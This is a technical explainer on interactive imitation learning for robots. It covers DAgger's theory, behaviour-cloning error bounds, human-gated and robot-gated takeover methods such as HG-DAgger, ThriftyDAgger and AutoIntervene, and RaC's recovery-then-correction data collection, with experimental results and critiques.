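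A 1% average error rate can ruin every run. In a 100-step run, a policy that always errs on the first step and never on the others has that error rate, and if the first mistake is irreversible, it can lose the whole run. The expected loss is smaller when the errors are spread out. If each step carries an independent 1% risk of an irreversible mistake, and every step from then on counts as failed, an average of about 37 of the 100 steps fail.

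The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because ε is the error rate on the policy's own states in DAgger's bound and on the expert's states in the other. A low error rate is usually harder to achieve on the policy's own states, which include those it reaches after making mistakes. DAgger's guarantee therefore depends on a separate argument that its rounds of retraining achieve a low error rate on those states.

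### Why retraining on all the data works

Ross and colleagues took this argument from online learning, the study of sequential decisions against a changing target. In each round, a learner commits to a policy and then receives a loss function that scores it. The learner's regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

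The loss in round i measures disagreement with the expert in the states that round's policy visited. The current policy's loss is therefore its error rate on its own states, which is the quantity in the second bound. Training on all the data so far means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far, a strategy called Follow-The-Leader. It has no regret when the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single minimum.

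If ε_N is the average loss of the best policy in hindsight and γ_N is the regret, the DAgger policies have an average error of at most ε_N + γ_N on their own states. At least one of them must be as good as the average. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the contribution of the regret to the total cost shrinks to a constant, leaving

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1).

The result guarantees that at least one policy in the sequence is good, but not necessarily the last. It also assumes unlimited runs per round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds that Ross and colleagues can prove sufficient grows with u²T², although they expect a finer analysis to reduce this. For T = 100, T² alone is 10,000, while their experiments used 20 rounds. The loss of a neural network is also not convex in its parameters, so for today's policies the theorem explains why the method is sensible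 but guarantees little.

### The first experiments

The first test used *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, on a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off at any point. A human expert supplied the correct steering for each image. The policy computed the steering five times a second as a linear function of the image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. SMILe, an earlier method that mixes policies from successive rounds, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15.

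In *Super Mario Bros.*, a planning program with full access to the game's internal state served as the expert. Each round added 5,000 labelled frames, and the score was the average distance Mario travelled on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger reached 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round and 3,030 with β_i = 0.5^(i−1). Behaviour cloning stalled at a lower score because the planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its runs never showed how to get past one from right beside it. The cloned Mario would end up pressed against an obstacle and stay there. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the planner labelled those frames, and later policies learned to jump free.

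The third test was handwriting recognition, where the program read about 6,600 words letter by letter, using its previous guess to help identify the next letter. Reading each letter independently gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the program's own guesses, reached 85.5%. The gain was small, but a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, unlike a steering error, which changes the whole view.

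These experiments did not fully separate the value of the policy's own states from the value of extra labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) separated the two using a simulated arm that pushes clutter aside until it can grasp a target. With 26,373 labels in states the teacher had reached, the policy succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes. With the same number of labels in states the learner had reached, it succeeded in 87.8%. Increasing the teacher-state labels to 111,555 raised success only to 78.8%, while DAgger reached 90.7% with that many. Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round, which raised success to 87.1%. The experiment shows that labels are more useful in states the learner reaches, but not how well a person would supply them, because the teacher was another trained policy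 that knew every object's exact position.

### Why labels can add what ranking cannot

DAgger only needs the policy to reach the state where the behaviour is missing, because the expert supplies the right action, even if the policy would never sample it. A robot that leaves every dropped hanger on the table therefore still produces plenty of states for the expert to label. Ranking, by contrast, needs a clip that shows the behaviour or something close to it.

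The training updates differ in the same way. Suppose a policy chooses among a few discrete actions by scoring each one and converting the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If the right action has probability p, a step of behaviour cloning on the expert's label raises that action's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the action is rare. If the policy instead learns from its own attempts, with a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for any other, the average increase is proportional to p(1 − p), because the policy must first try the action. When p = 0.0001, the increase from the label is 10,000 times larger. At p = 0, the policy learns nothing from its own attempts, while a step on the label still raises the score by the full amount.

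A recovery also takes many steps, so to retrieve the hanger by chance, the policy would have to produce a sequence of unlikely actions in a single run. DAgger's labels supervise each step separately, so training on the recovery can begin before the robot has completed it.

### What the guarantee assumes

DAgger's theory assumes an expert who can give the right action in any state. A planning program can do this, but people find it harder, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that constant switching between policy and expert makes corrections difficult to give. Wrong labels directly harm the policy because the algorithm trains on every label as if it were correct. *Physical AI* therefore endorses aggregation only when the corrections are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

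DAgger's benefit also depends on how much the expert knows. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compared three kinds of expert on the same problem and found that DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly with the expert that had full information. With the other two, DAgger did only marginally better than training without interaction, and with one of them it more than doubled the training time.

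The next assumption, that some policy in the available class can fit the labels, can also fail when the expert uses information the policy lacks. If a hanger is hidden behind the arm, two states that need different actions can produce the same camera image. No policy given only that image can match the expert in both states, so ε_N stays high however many labels the expert provides. Memory can help, since the camera may have captured the hanger a moment earlier. Boyalakuntla and colleagues gave their policy such a memory, and removing it lowered the success rate from 90.7% to 85.8%.

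DAgger also depends on mistakes being reversible, which is what a small u means. A robot can usually recover from dropping a hanger, but not from dropping a glass. When u is large, the policy has to avoid the mistake in the first place, and labels for the moments after it are of little use. Collecting those labels may also be unacceptable, because the original form of DAgger lets a half-trained policy act until the end of the run. This did little harm in a video game, but it would be dangerous to let a car keep driving itself after it had failed to yield to a pedestrian.

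### Does interaction help in theory?

For more than a decade, the gap between T² and uT was the standard theoretical argument for interactive imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap came from how earlier work had trained and analysed behaviour cloning. They considered cloning with the usual −log π(a | o) loss. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite class of policies Π, then with n demonstrations and probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

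8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The length of the run does not appear, except through R. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows linearly with T instead of quadratically.

The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they follow the same path, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. A low chance of any disagreement during the expert's runs therefore means an equally low chance during the learner's own runs. The loss in a run with a disagreement is at most R.

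Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method can improve on this linear growth in general, even when every mistake is easy to undo. In their tests on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall, with rewards rescaled for length, did not grow significantly with longer runs. In a third task, closing nested brackets in the right order, the shortfall did grow, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex expert.

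This result weakens the case for DAgger less than it seems to. The guarantee assumes that the learner's policy class contains the expert, which is doubtful when a person can see or remember things that the robot can't. It also covers only how often the policy goes wrong, not whether it can recover. A cloned policy can satisfy it by hardly ever dropping a hanger, without having learned what to do with one that has landed on the table.

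Foster and colleagues give an example in which learning to recover from a mistake is much easier than learning to avoid it. In a two-step task, the expert's first action follows a complicated pattern that takes many demonstrations to learn, but a simple second action can repair any bad first one. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated pattern because the expert's demonstrations never include the repair. DAgger can get the first action wrong, learn the repair from the expert and match the expert's reward after a small number of episodes. They call the example somewhat contrived, but the shirt robot may well be in a similar position, since never fumbling a hanger on soft cloth is probably harder to learn than picking it up after a fumble.

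How labelling is counted matters too. Foster and colleagues counted whole labelled runs, whereas Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted labelled states. Their algorithm STAGGER runs the current policy, asks the expert to label one randomly chosen state and updates the policy at once. If an interactive label costs C times as much as one step of an ordinary demonstration, STAGGER has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning when C is well below R/u, which is 20 for R = 100 and u = 5. The advantage disappears when mistakes are hard to undo or labels are expensive. In tests on four simulated walking and running bodies, STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning on several with half as many labels. These tests used pretrained networks as the expert and treated practice runs as free, which they are not on a real robot.

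Li and Zhang also show why it is usually best to begin with demonstrations. In their example, an agent travels along the edge of a cliff, where a wrong step is fatal. Now and then it drifts onto a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to a rest area that it can leave only if it knows how. The expert never enters the rest area, so demonstrations never show the way out. An agent that starts with interaction alone keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned much else. The hybrid method, WARM-STAGGER, learns the cliff edge from demonstrations and then needs only a few expert labels to learn how to leave the rest area. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, behaviour cloning still did poorly after its demonstrations had covered 80% of the slope. With the same total number of labels, the hybrid method did much better than demonstrations or interaction alone, provided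 it started with enough demonstrations.

### When actions are continuous

All these guarantees rely on the learner matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. This is reasonable for the buttons of a game controller, but a robot's joint command is a real number, and a learned command will almost never equal the expert's exactly. Counted strictly, the error rate ε is therefore 1 even for an excellent policy. Rounding actions into bins makes exact matches possible again but introduces a rounding error. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), that error adds to the one from limited data, and in general their combined effect grows at least in proportion to the length of the run.

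Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, instead measured how far the policy's action is from the expert's, and found that small errors can compound much faster than T². They constructed tasks in which the error of any smooth, deterministic policy trained only on the expert's runs grows during use at least in proportion to 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 over 100 steps. This happens even though the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance fades without correction. If the system may be unstable, the factor can be 2^T for every method that learns from expert runs alone, so an initial error of one thousandth reaches the ceiling in roughly ten steps.

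The proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's data. They differ only in how they respond to a push in a direction the expert never goes, and a correction that stabilizes one makes the other diverge. From the expert's data alone, the learner can only guess which correction to use. An expert who labels the states the learner visits can show it the right one.

Two other methods provide some of DAgger's benefit without repeated rounds with an expert. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that executing actions in sufficiently long chunks prevents errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable by itself. A robot arm with a low-level controller that tracks target positions comes close to this condition. For less stable systems, the paper adds random noise to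 the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, so that the recordings show the expert correcting small deviations. In a simulated running task, adding noise did about as well as more elaborate interactive methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than adding noise, because the learner's early runs were so poor that it learned little from the labels for them.

Noise of this kind only produces states close to the expert's path. For the shirt robot, it would create tilted hangers and off-centre grips for the expert to correct, and training on those corrections might prevent many drops. It would rarely put a hanger on the table, so someone would still need to demonstrate how to pick one up.

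## Who decides when the human takes over?

DAgger's expert has to label the states the policy visits without controlling the robot, which is hard for a person. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes this problem in an early use of DAgger on a real drone. Pilots could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but not how sharply it should turn, because moving the joystick did not change the flight. They also had to react to turns they hadn't expected, so their labels came late. Their labels improved when the camera image included a line that moved with the joystick.

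Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared policies trained only on demonstrations with policies trained partly on labelled runs of the robot. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each began by giving 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 of the robot's own runs, watching them at half speed and marking with a mouse what the robot should have done. Policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled runs.

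Five of the students also tried to reproduce their own steering in the labelling program. The correlation between their labels and their actual commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm. Poor labels may not explain the whole gap, because the robot's runs also contained harder situations, such as having to back away from the cluster. In the simulated clutter experiment, by contrast, labels in the learner's own states were more useful, but a trained network supplied them instead of a person.

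### HG-DAgger: the person takes over at will

The more general version of DAgger switches control between expert and policy at random, so a driver who turns the wheel finds that the car responds only some of the time, which feels like a lag in the steering. According to *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), people change how they drive in response, often by overcorrecting, and the policy then learns from the distorted actions.

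In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), a person watches the policy drive and takes control when the situation looks unsafe. They steer back to safety without interference from the policy, so they always feel the effect of their actions, and then hand control back. Only the actions from these takeovers go into the training data, and each correction starts from a state the policy reached by itself.

Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to learn where the policy is unreliable. Their policy is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained for the same task, whose outputs tend to disagree more in unfamiliar situations. If C is the covariance matrix of those outputs, the policy's doubt is

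d = ‖diag(C)‖₂,

the square root of the sum of the squared variances. The system logs the doubt at every takeover and sets a threshold τ equal to the mean of the last quarter of the log. It ignores earlier takeovers because they involved less-trained policies. In this study, τ played no part in deciding when to take over. Kelly and colleagues used it afterwards to predict where the finished policy would drive safely.

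In the driving test, a car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. The policy received distances, heading and speed instead of camera images. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human labels and added about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger or further behaviour cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that apparent steering lag degraded the driver's labels.

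The doubt threshold τ separated safe starting states from dangerous ones well. The final policy had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started in states with doubt below τ, compared with 7.5 collisions (12 times as many) and 12.1 road departures (20 times as many) when it started above τ.

Kelly and colleagues then repeated the training on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. Over five obstacle layouts, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the HG-DAgger policy had none. HG-DAgger's distribution of steering angles was also 21.1% closer to the human driver's than DAgger's. But the reported rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre, so one more incident could have changed the ranking. Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason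 for further testing.

They also warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't recognise and react to danger quickly. In practice, people often intervene late. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to intervene once its progress had stalled. Judged by a reference estimate of each action's value, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

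*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models the human observer as someone who takes over only after the policy's accumulated error passes a threshold. A higher threshold means a later takeover, which affects what the policy can learn. If the operator of a shirt-hanging robot reacts only when the hanger hits the table, the recording shows how to pick up the hanger but not how to correct the bad grip that caused the drop.

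### Letting the policy ask for help

Human gating also requires someone to watch the robot even when nothing is going wrong. Robot-gated methods avoid this by having the system request a takeover. The rule that triggers the request then has to predict when the policy needs help.

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the policy's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a fixed threshold. Zhang and Cho chose a threshold that classed about a fifth of the initial training examples as unsafe. The expert drives whenever the network predicts a difference above the threshold, and only those states enter the training data. In a racing simulator, a cloned policy with this safeguard drove without failure while giving the expert control 7% of the time on empty roads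 and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of training, the policy also drove perfectly without the safeguard. However, the expert was a program, so switching control back and forth placed no burden on a person.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) used disagreement within an ensemble as the warning sign, and Kelly and colleagues adopted this idea for their measure of doubt. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes EnsembleDAgger's rule as letting the policy act only if its networks agree and their average action is close to the expert's. Checking the second condition requires an action from the expert at every step, so a human expert would never be free to do anything else.

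A person also needs time to stop other work, take the controls and understand the situation. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) expresses this time as a latency L for each switch between robot and human control, where one unit is the time needed for one action. Ten two-action takeovers involve 20 switches and take 20L + 20 units. Two ten-action takeovers provide the same number of corrections in 4L + 20 units. If L is 10, the totals are 220 and 60.

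LazyDAgger uses different thresholds for starting and ending a takeover, to avoid constantly switching control back and forth. It hands control to the person when the predicted disagreement between policy and person exceeds one threshold, and returns it only when the actual disagreement falls below a lower one. It also adds noise to the person's actions so that the corrections cover more states. In three simulated tasks, with a trained agent in the person's role, LazyDAgger switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger and matched DAgger's performance. It also reduced switching by 60% when a real robot manipulated fabric.

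*BlenDAgger* (2026) avoids switching by blending the person's corrections with the policy's actions. Kelly and colleagues' concern about drivers who feel only partly in control may also apply to blending.

### ThriftyDAgger: asking within a budget

Disagreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of danger. A robot arm can safely take many paths through empty space, but an error of a few millimetres matters when it closes its gripper. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines two other estimates.

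Novelty measures how unfamiliar a state is. Five networks, trained on different random resamples of the person's actions, each propose an action, and the novelty is the variance of their proposals, averaged over the components of the action. Risk measures how likely the policy is to fail from the current state, including in familiar states that require precision. To estimate it, another network learns

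Q(s, a) = E[Σ γ^(t′−t) · 1_G(s_t′)], summed over t′ from t onwards,

where s and a are the state and action at time t, and 1_G equals 1 when the robot has reached its goal and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at the goal, so the sum is the probability of success, discounted slightly for delay by γ = 0.9999. The risk is 1 − Q. The network learns from both the person's and the policy's actions, and it only has to be accurate enough to distinguish risky states from others.

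The system requests a takeover when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It returns control when the policy's proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below a second, lower threshold.

The user sets a budget α, the share of time steps at which the system may ask for help, rather than choosing these thresholds directly. With α = 0.01, both takeover thresholds are set at the 99th percentile of the values in states the policy has visited. The return threshold for risk is the median, and the one for disagreement is the average difference between the two actions in states the person has visited. Because novelty and risk each have a 1% allowance, the total can approach 2%. In the main experiment, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

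With a percentile threshold, the number of requests also depends little on how good the policy is. A policy that rarely fails still has a riskiest 1% of states, so it will still trigger requests, while one that fails constantly may need far more help than the budget allows. The budget limits the number of requests but not how long each takeover lasts.

In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Every interactive method started with 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 further steps, shared between the person and the policy.

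| Method | Takeovers in training | Human actions during takeovers | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 of 100 |

Behaviour cloning with 45 demonstrations succeeded 24 times, and ThriftyDAgger without either novelty or risk succeeded 49 times. Hoque and colleagues conclude that their rule obtains corrections at least as informative as those a person would choose to give. The success rates are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because ThriftyDAgger collected about 2.4 times as many human actions as HG-DAgger, and the extra data alone might explain its lead.

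The comparison between SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger is more informative about timing. The two methods used similar numbers of human actions, but HG-DAgger's policy succeeded more than twice as often. SafeDAgger's takeovers averaged fewer than five actions, while HG-DAgger's averaged about 14. This fits the view that people give better corrections when they keep control longer.

Whether ThriftyDAgger saves effort depends on how much effort watching takes. If only takeovers count, it required less effort than HG-DAgger only if the switching in each takeover took longer than about 60 actions. But HG-DAgger also required the person to watch the thousands of steps the policy took by itself.

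ThriftyDAgger did not consistently outperform HG-DAgger. In simulated block stacking, it succeeded in 52 of 100 trials and HG-DAgger in 56. When a real surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10, while a policy trained only on the original demonstrations never succeeded.

The advantage was clearer when one person supervised several robots. Ten participants each looked after three simulated robots threading rings. With the robot-gated methods, they played a memory card game until a chime called them to help, while with HG-DAgger they watched all three robots instead. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with either LazyDAgger or HG-DAgger, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants found 33.0 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 20.9 with LazyDAgger and 17.7 with SafeDAgger. They also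 reported less mental strain and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. The study did not measure how much the policies learned from the help.

### AutoIntervene: when to hand control back

Ending a takeover too early leaves the policy in trouble, and ending it too late wastes the person's time. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, August 2026) focuses on when to start and end takeovers for policies that output chunks of actions. Such a policy may keep moving smoothly after a missed grasp, so its motion gives little sign that anything is wrong.

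AutoIntervene stores features of the camera images from each moment in the policy's training trajectories, along with the 40 actions that followed. It finds stored moments that look like the current one and checks whether the policy's proposed actions resemble the stored actions. If the images or the actions match too poorly in two successive checks, the operator takes over.

During the takeover, the policy keeps proposing actions but doesn't execute them. The monitor returns control to the policy after two proposals in a row have good matches in memory. While the policy is in control, the monitor searches only stored moments from around the current stage of the task, because similar images can call for different actions at different stages. After a takeover, it searches the whole memory, because the operator may have completed part of the task.

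Tang and Zhi set the thresholds using six successful demonstrations that they kept out of training. The takeover thresholds mark the cutoff for the worst 5% of scores from these demonstrations, and the return thresholds mark the cutoff for the worst 30%. The policy therefore needs better scores to regain control than to keep it.

AutoIntervene was tested on seven real-world tasks with two robot arms, such as folding a towel and packing a lidded box. Each policy started with 30 demonstrations. Two rounds of AutoIntervene, with corrections from five successful rollouts per round, raised average success from 30.9% to 80.0%. The same procedure reached 68.6% when a person decided when to take over and when to hand back control, and adding ten full demonstrations instead reached 56.0%.

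AutoIntervene's corrections took an average of 122.9 seconds of operator control per task, compared with 179.9 for human gating and 465.5 for the extra demonstrations. That is about 74% less than collecting full demonstrations. These figures don't include the time an operator spends waiting while the policy runs. Human gating had one more success in 25 trials on each of two tasks.

Tang and Zhi attribute the advantage over human gating partly to how corrections end. An operator may keep control after the robot has recovered, so the recording continues into states the policy already handles. New corrections make up a fixed one-third of the training samples, so any routine motion in them reduces the share that shows recovery. If a correction consists of four seconds of recovery and six seconds of routine motion, only about 13% of all samples show the recovery, instead of 33%. Full demonstrations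 have this problem to a greater degree, since most of each recording shows the task going normally.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it, because the human and automatic rules also started takeovers at different times. A direct test would trim the ends of the human corrections and retrain the policy on what remained.

### Taking over before the mistake

All these rules can leave the person reacting to an error already under way. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) instead presents PHIL, a system that shows the operator the policy's next movements by drawing the gripper's predicted path in the real workspace through a headset. The preview covers 1.5 seconds and updates every half second. An operator who sees that the gripper is about to miss a carrot can take over before it does.

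PHIL still leaves the person to decide when to intervene, and uses preferences only to train the policy. During a takeover, it pairs each path the operator rejected with the motion the robot carried out instead, and trains the policy to favour that motion. With five correction episodes per condition, PHIL achieved an average success rate of 70.3% with a diffusion policy, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger with ordinary takeovers. With X-VLA, a pretrained VLA, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%.

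Earlier takeovers alone did not produce this improvement. When Jiang and colleagues trained the diffusion policy by behaviour cloning on early corrections instead of late ones, success rose on two of four tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on another. With preference training, early corrections did better on all four.

Early takeovers clearly reduced unnecessary recoveries, in which the robot makes a recovery movement although nothing has gone wrong. Across 120 successful episodes, policies cloned from late corrections did this 214 times, compared with 21 times for those cloned from early corrections.

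If the goal is to add a recovery, however, the operator can intervene too early. If the operator fixes the grip before the hanger falls, the policy may drop fewer hangers, but the recording won't show how to pick one up. Under behaviour cloning, a mixture of two early and three late episodes beat either kind alone on every task, which suggests that the policy learns different things from each kind. The same mixture made PHIL's preference training much worse, with success between 0% and 20%.

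### Missed failures and false alarms

Measures of doubt can miss a policy that is confidently wrong. If every network in an ensemble learned from recordings in which the arm always goes to the collar next, they may all agree to go there even after the hanger has dropped. A risk estimate trained on similar failures can help. Otherwise, the system needs evidence from outside the policy.

Tang and Zhi tested this by moving a box five centimetres just before the robot tried to open its lid. In ten such trials, AutoIntervene requested help after every failed grasp, and it raised no false alarms in ten normal trials. Their adaptation of LazyDAgger caught 40% of the failures but interrupted 80% of the normal trials. RND-DAgger, which measures how unfamiliar a state looks, caught 80% and interrupted 90%. They tested only one task and adapted the baselines themselves, so the exact rates may not carry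 over to other robots.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) decides when the human takes over by using a separate model that estimates progress from the camera images and the instruction. A sharp fall in progress, such as a dropped object, triggers a takeover, and so does a long period without improvement, such as repeated missed grasps. The rule does not depend on the policy's confidence, and its settings were the same for every task. On four real-world tasks, two rounds of training raised average success from 49% to 64%, compared with 53% for ThriftyDAgger and 55% for Diff-DAgger, which uses the policy's own uncertainty. ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger both often interrupted runs that were going well.

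False alarms matter more as the policy improves. Suppose a gate catches every failure but also interrupts 10% of successful runs. If the policy fails half the time, 1,000 runs produce 500 useful requests for help and 50 false ones. Once it fails only 5% of the time, the same gate produces 50 useful requests and 95 false ones. A person who gets mostly false alarms may start to respond more slowly, which brings back the problem of human observers intervening too late.

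A progress monitor also has to wait until something has gone wrong, and Li and colleagues note that a robot may repeat failed grasps for several seconds before the monitor reacts. This delay is acceptable when the robot is failing to pick up a hanger from a table, but not when a car is failing to yield to a pedestrian. An attentive driver is still safer in that case, because they can brake before the policy's mistake shows in the car's progress.

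## What should the person demonstrate after taking over?

When the hanger snags in the collar, the operator who takes over can correct, by working it through, or recover first, by pulling it out to try again. Either approach may get the shirt onto the hanger, but the policy learns something different from each. Without instructions, operators mostly correct. Hu and colleagues argue that they should recover first, and their method, RaC, requires this.

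### Recovery and correction

For data collection, Hu and colleagues distinguish recovery from correction by the state the operator's actions lead to. After a takeover at time t, a recovery segment ends in a state like those the original demonstrations passed through before t, while a correction segment ends in a state like those they reached after t. Picking up a dropped hanger and holding it above the shirt is a recovery, because every demonstration passed through that state.

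A recovery can undo progress. For example, a robot that pulls a hanger out of a collar is further from finishing than before. Earlier methods such as HG-DAgger treated the operator's actions as an expert's best way to complete the task, and by that standard such a recovery is a poor demonstration.

The argument for retreating is that it is easier to learn than pushing forward. Before an insertion, the hanger can be almost anywhere above the shirt, but the insertion only works if the tip goes through the collar, so going back takes less precision and probably fewer examples. It also returns the robot to situations where the policy already has plenty of training data, and the correction that follows adds more. If the operator pushes forward from a snag instead, the recording covers one unusual snag, and the next one may look quite different.

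This reasoning assumes that the robot can go back. A car that is failing to yield to a pedestrian can't return to the moment before it should have slowed down, so the driver can only demonstrate braking from where the car is.

### How RaC collects data

RaC starts with a policy trained on full demonstrations. In each later round, operators watch the newest policy and take over when it seems about to fail. They follow two rules:

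1. Every takeover begins with a recovery, followed by a correction that completes the current stage of the task.
2. The episode ends as soon as the takeover does.

The second rule keeps the robot from practising later stages from a state the operator helped to create, which may differ from the states the policy reaches alone. Stopping also leaves more of the data budget for the early stages, which the policy has to pass before the later ones matter. However, operators can then correct a late stage only in runs where the policy gets that far unaided.

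Operators also need to know which states are familiar to the policy. Hu and colleagues used an image segmentation model to find the grippers in every overhead frame of the initial demonstrations. They turned these positions into a heatmap and laid it over the live camera view. When the policy fails to scoop up a burger with a spatula, for example, the operator moves the arm back to the marked area for that stage and scoops again. The heatmap shows only gripper positions seen from above, so the operator still has to judge whether the burger is in a position familiar to the policy.

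The training set contains the initial demonstrations, the human actions from takeovers, and any runs the policy completes without help. It excludes the robot's actions in runs that needed a takeover, since some of those actions led to the failure. The training loss is still the ordinary imitation loss, so any improvement has to come from the choice of data.

### What RaC achieved

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on three real tasks with two robot arms: hanging a shirt, sealing a container with a four-tab lid, and packing a burger into a takeaway box. They ran 60 trials of each policy on these tasks, and 100 on a fourth, simulated task, fitting blocks and sockets together. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed every stage of the task. Shirt hanging has five stages and box packing has seven.

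With 5 hours of data, RaC hung the shirt in 78.3% of trials. ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier system, had a 75.0% success rate after training on 5,345 demonstrations of a very similar task. The 89 hours usually given for that dataset is an estimate by Hu and colleagues, who assumed one minute per demonstration.

The two success rates are effectively equal. With 47 successes in 60 trials, the 95% confidence interval for RaC runs from about 66% to 87%. The amounts of data differ by roughly 18 to 1, but the two laboratories also used different robots, models and operators, and any of these could explain part of that difference. A comparison with GR-3, a larger model trained on 116 hours of shirt hanging plus other data, is even less reliable. Hu and colleagues estimated its 63.6% success rate by measuring the bars in a published diagram, and its robot also had to turn its base towards the clothes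 rack.

Their own laboratory comparison gives a better estimate of what the procedure contributes. They trained the same kind of policy on the same robot with either RaC data or more full demonstrations, and RaC needed at most half as much data for the same performance. They ran this comparison on only one real task, shirt hanging, because collecting enough full demonstrations for all three tasks would have cost too much. RaC also consistently outperformed HG-DAgger, which did better than full demonstrations.

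Experiments on the simulated task help explain RaC's lead over HG-DAgger. When operators could choose what to demonstrate, they recorded three to ten frames of correction for every frame of recovery, and the share of recovery fell sharply in later rounds. Under RaC's first rule, the ratio of correction to recovery stayed between 1:1 and 2:1. However, ending the episode after each takeover, without asking for recoveries, also improved on HG-DAgger. Part of RaC's advantage therefore comes from its second rule and not from teaching the robot to go back.

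Hu and colleagues also counted recoveries in the successful test runs. Policies from later rounds made more recoveries and succeeded more often, and the relationship was nearly linear. The researchers compare this to language models that answer better when they reason for longer. But this is a correlation across training rounds, and each round also added corrections that should have made the policy better at inserting the hanger on the first try. A more direct test would limit how many times a single trained policy may retry.

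### Why retrying helps, and when it doesn't

If each attempt to insert the hanger succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.4³, or 6.4%. The robot therefore succeeds within three attempts 93.6% of the time without getting any better at insertion.

The effect is larger in long tasks. A robot with a 60% chance of succeeding at each of five stages completes all five only 7.8% of the time. With up to three independent attempts per stage, its completion rate rises to 71.8%.

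The calculation assumes that the robot always gets back to a good starting state after a failure. If it does so after only 80% of failures, the chance of success within three attempts at one stage is 85.3% instead of 93.6%.

It also assumes that the chance of success stays the same after a failure. Suppose half the shirts are easy, with a 90% chance per attempt, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average success rate on the first attempt is still 60%, but the rate within three attempts is only 82.8%, because most of the shirts left after the first attempt are hard. If 60% of shirts always work and 40% never do, retrying doesn't raise the success rate.

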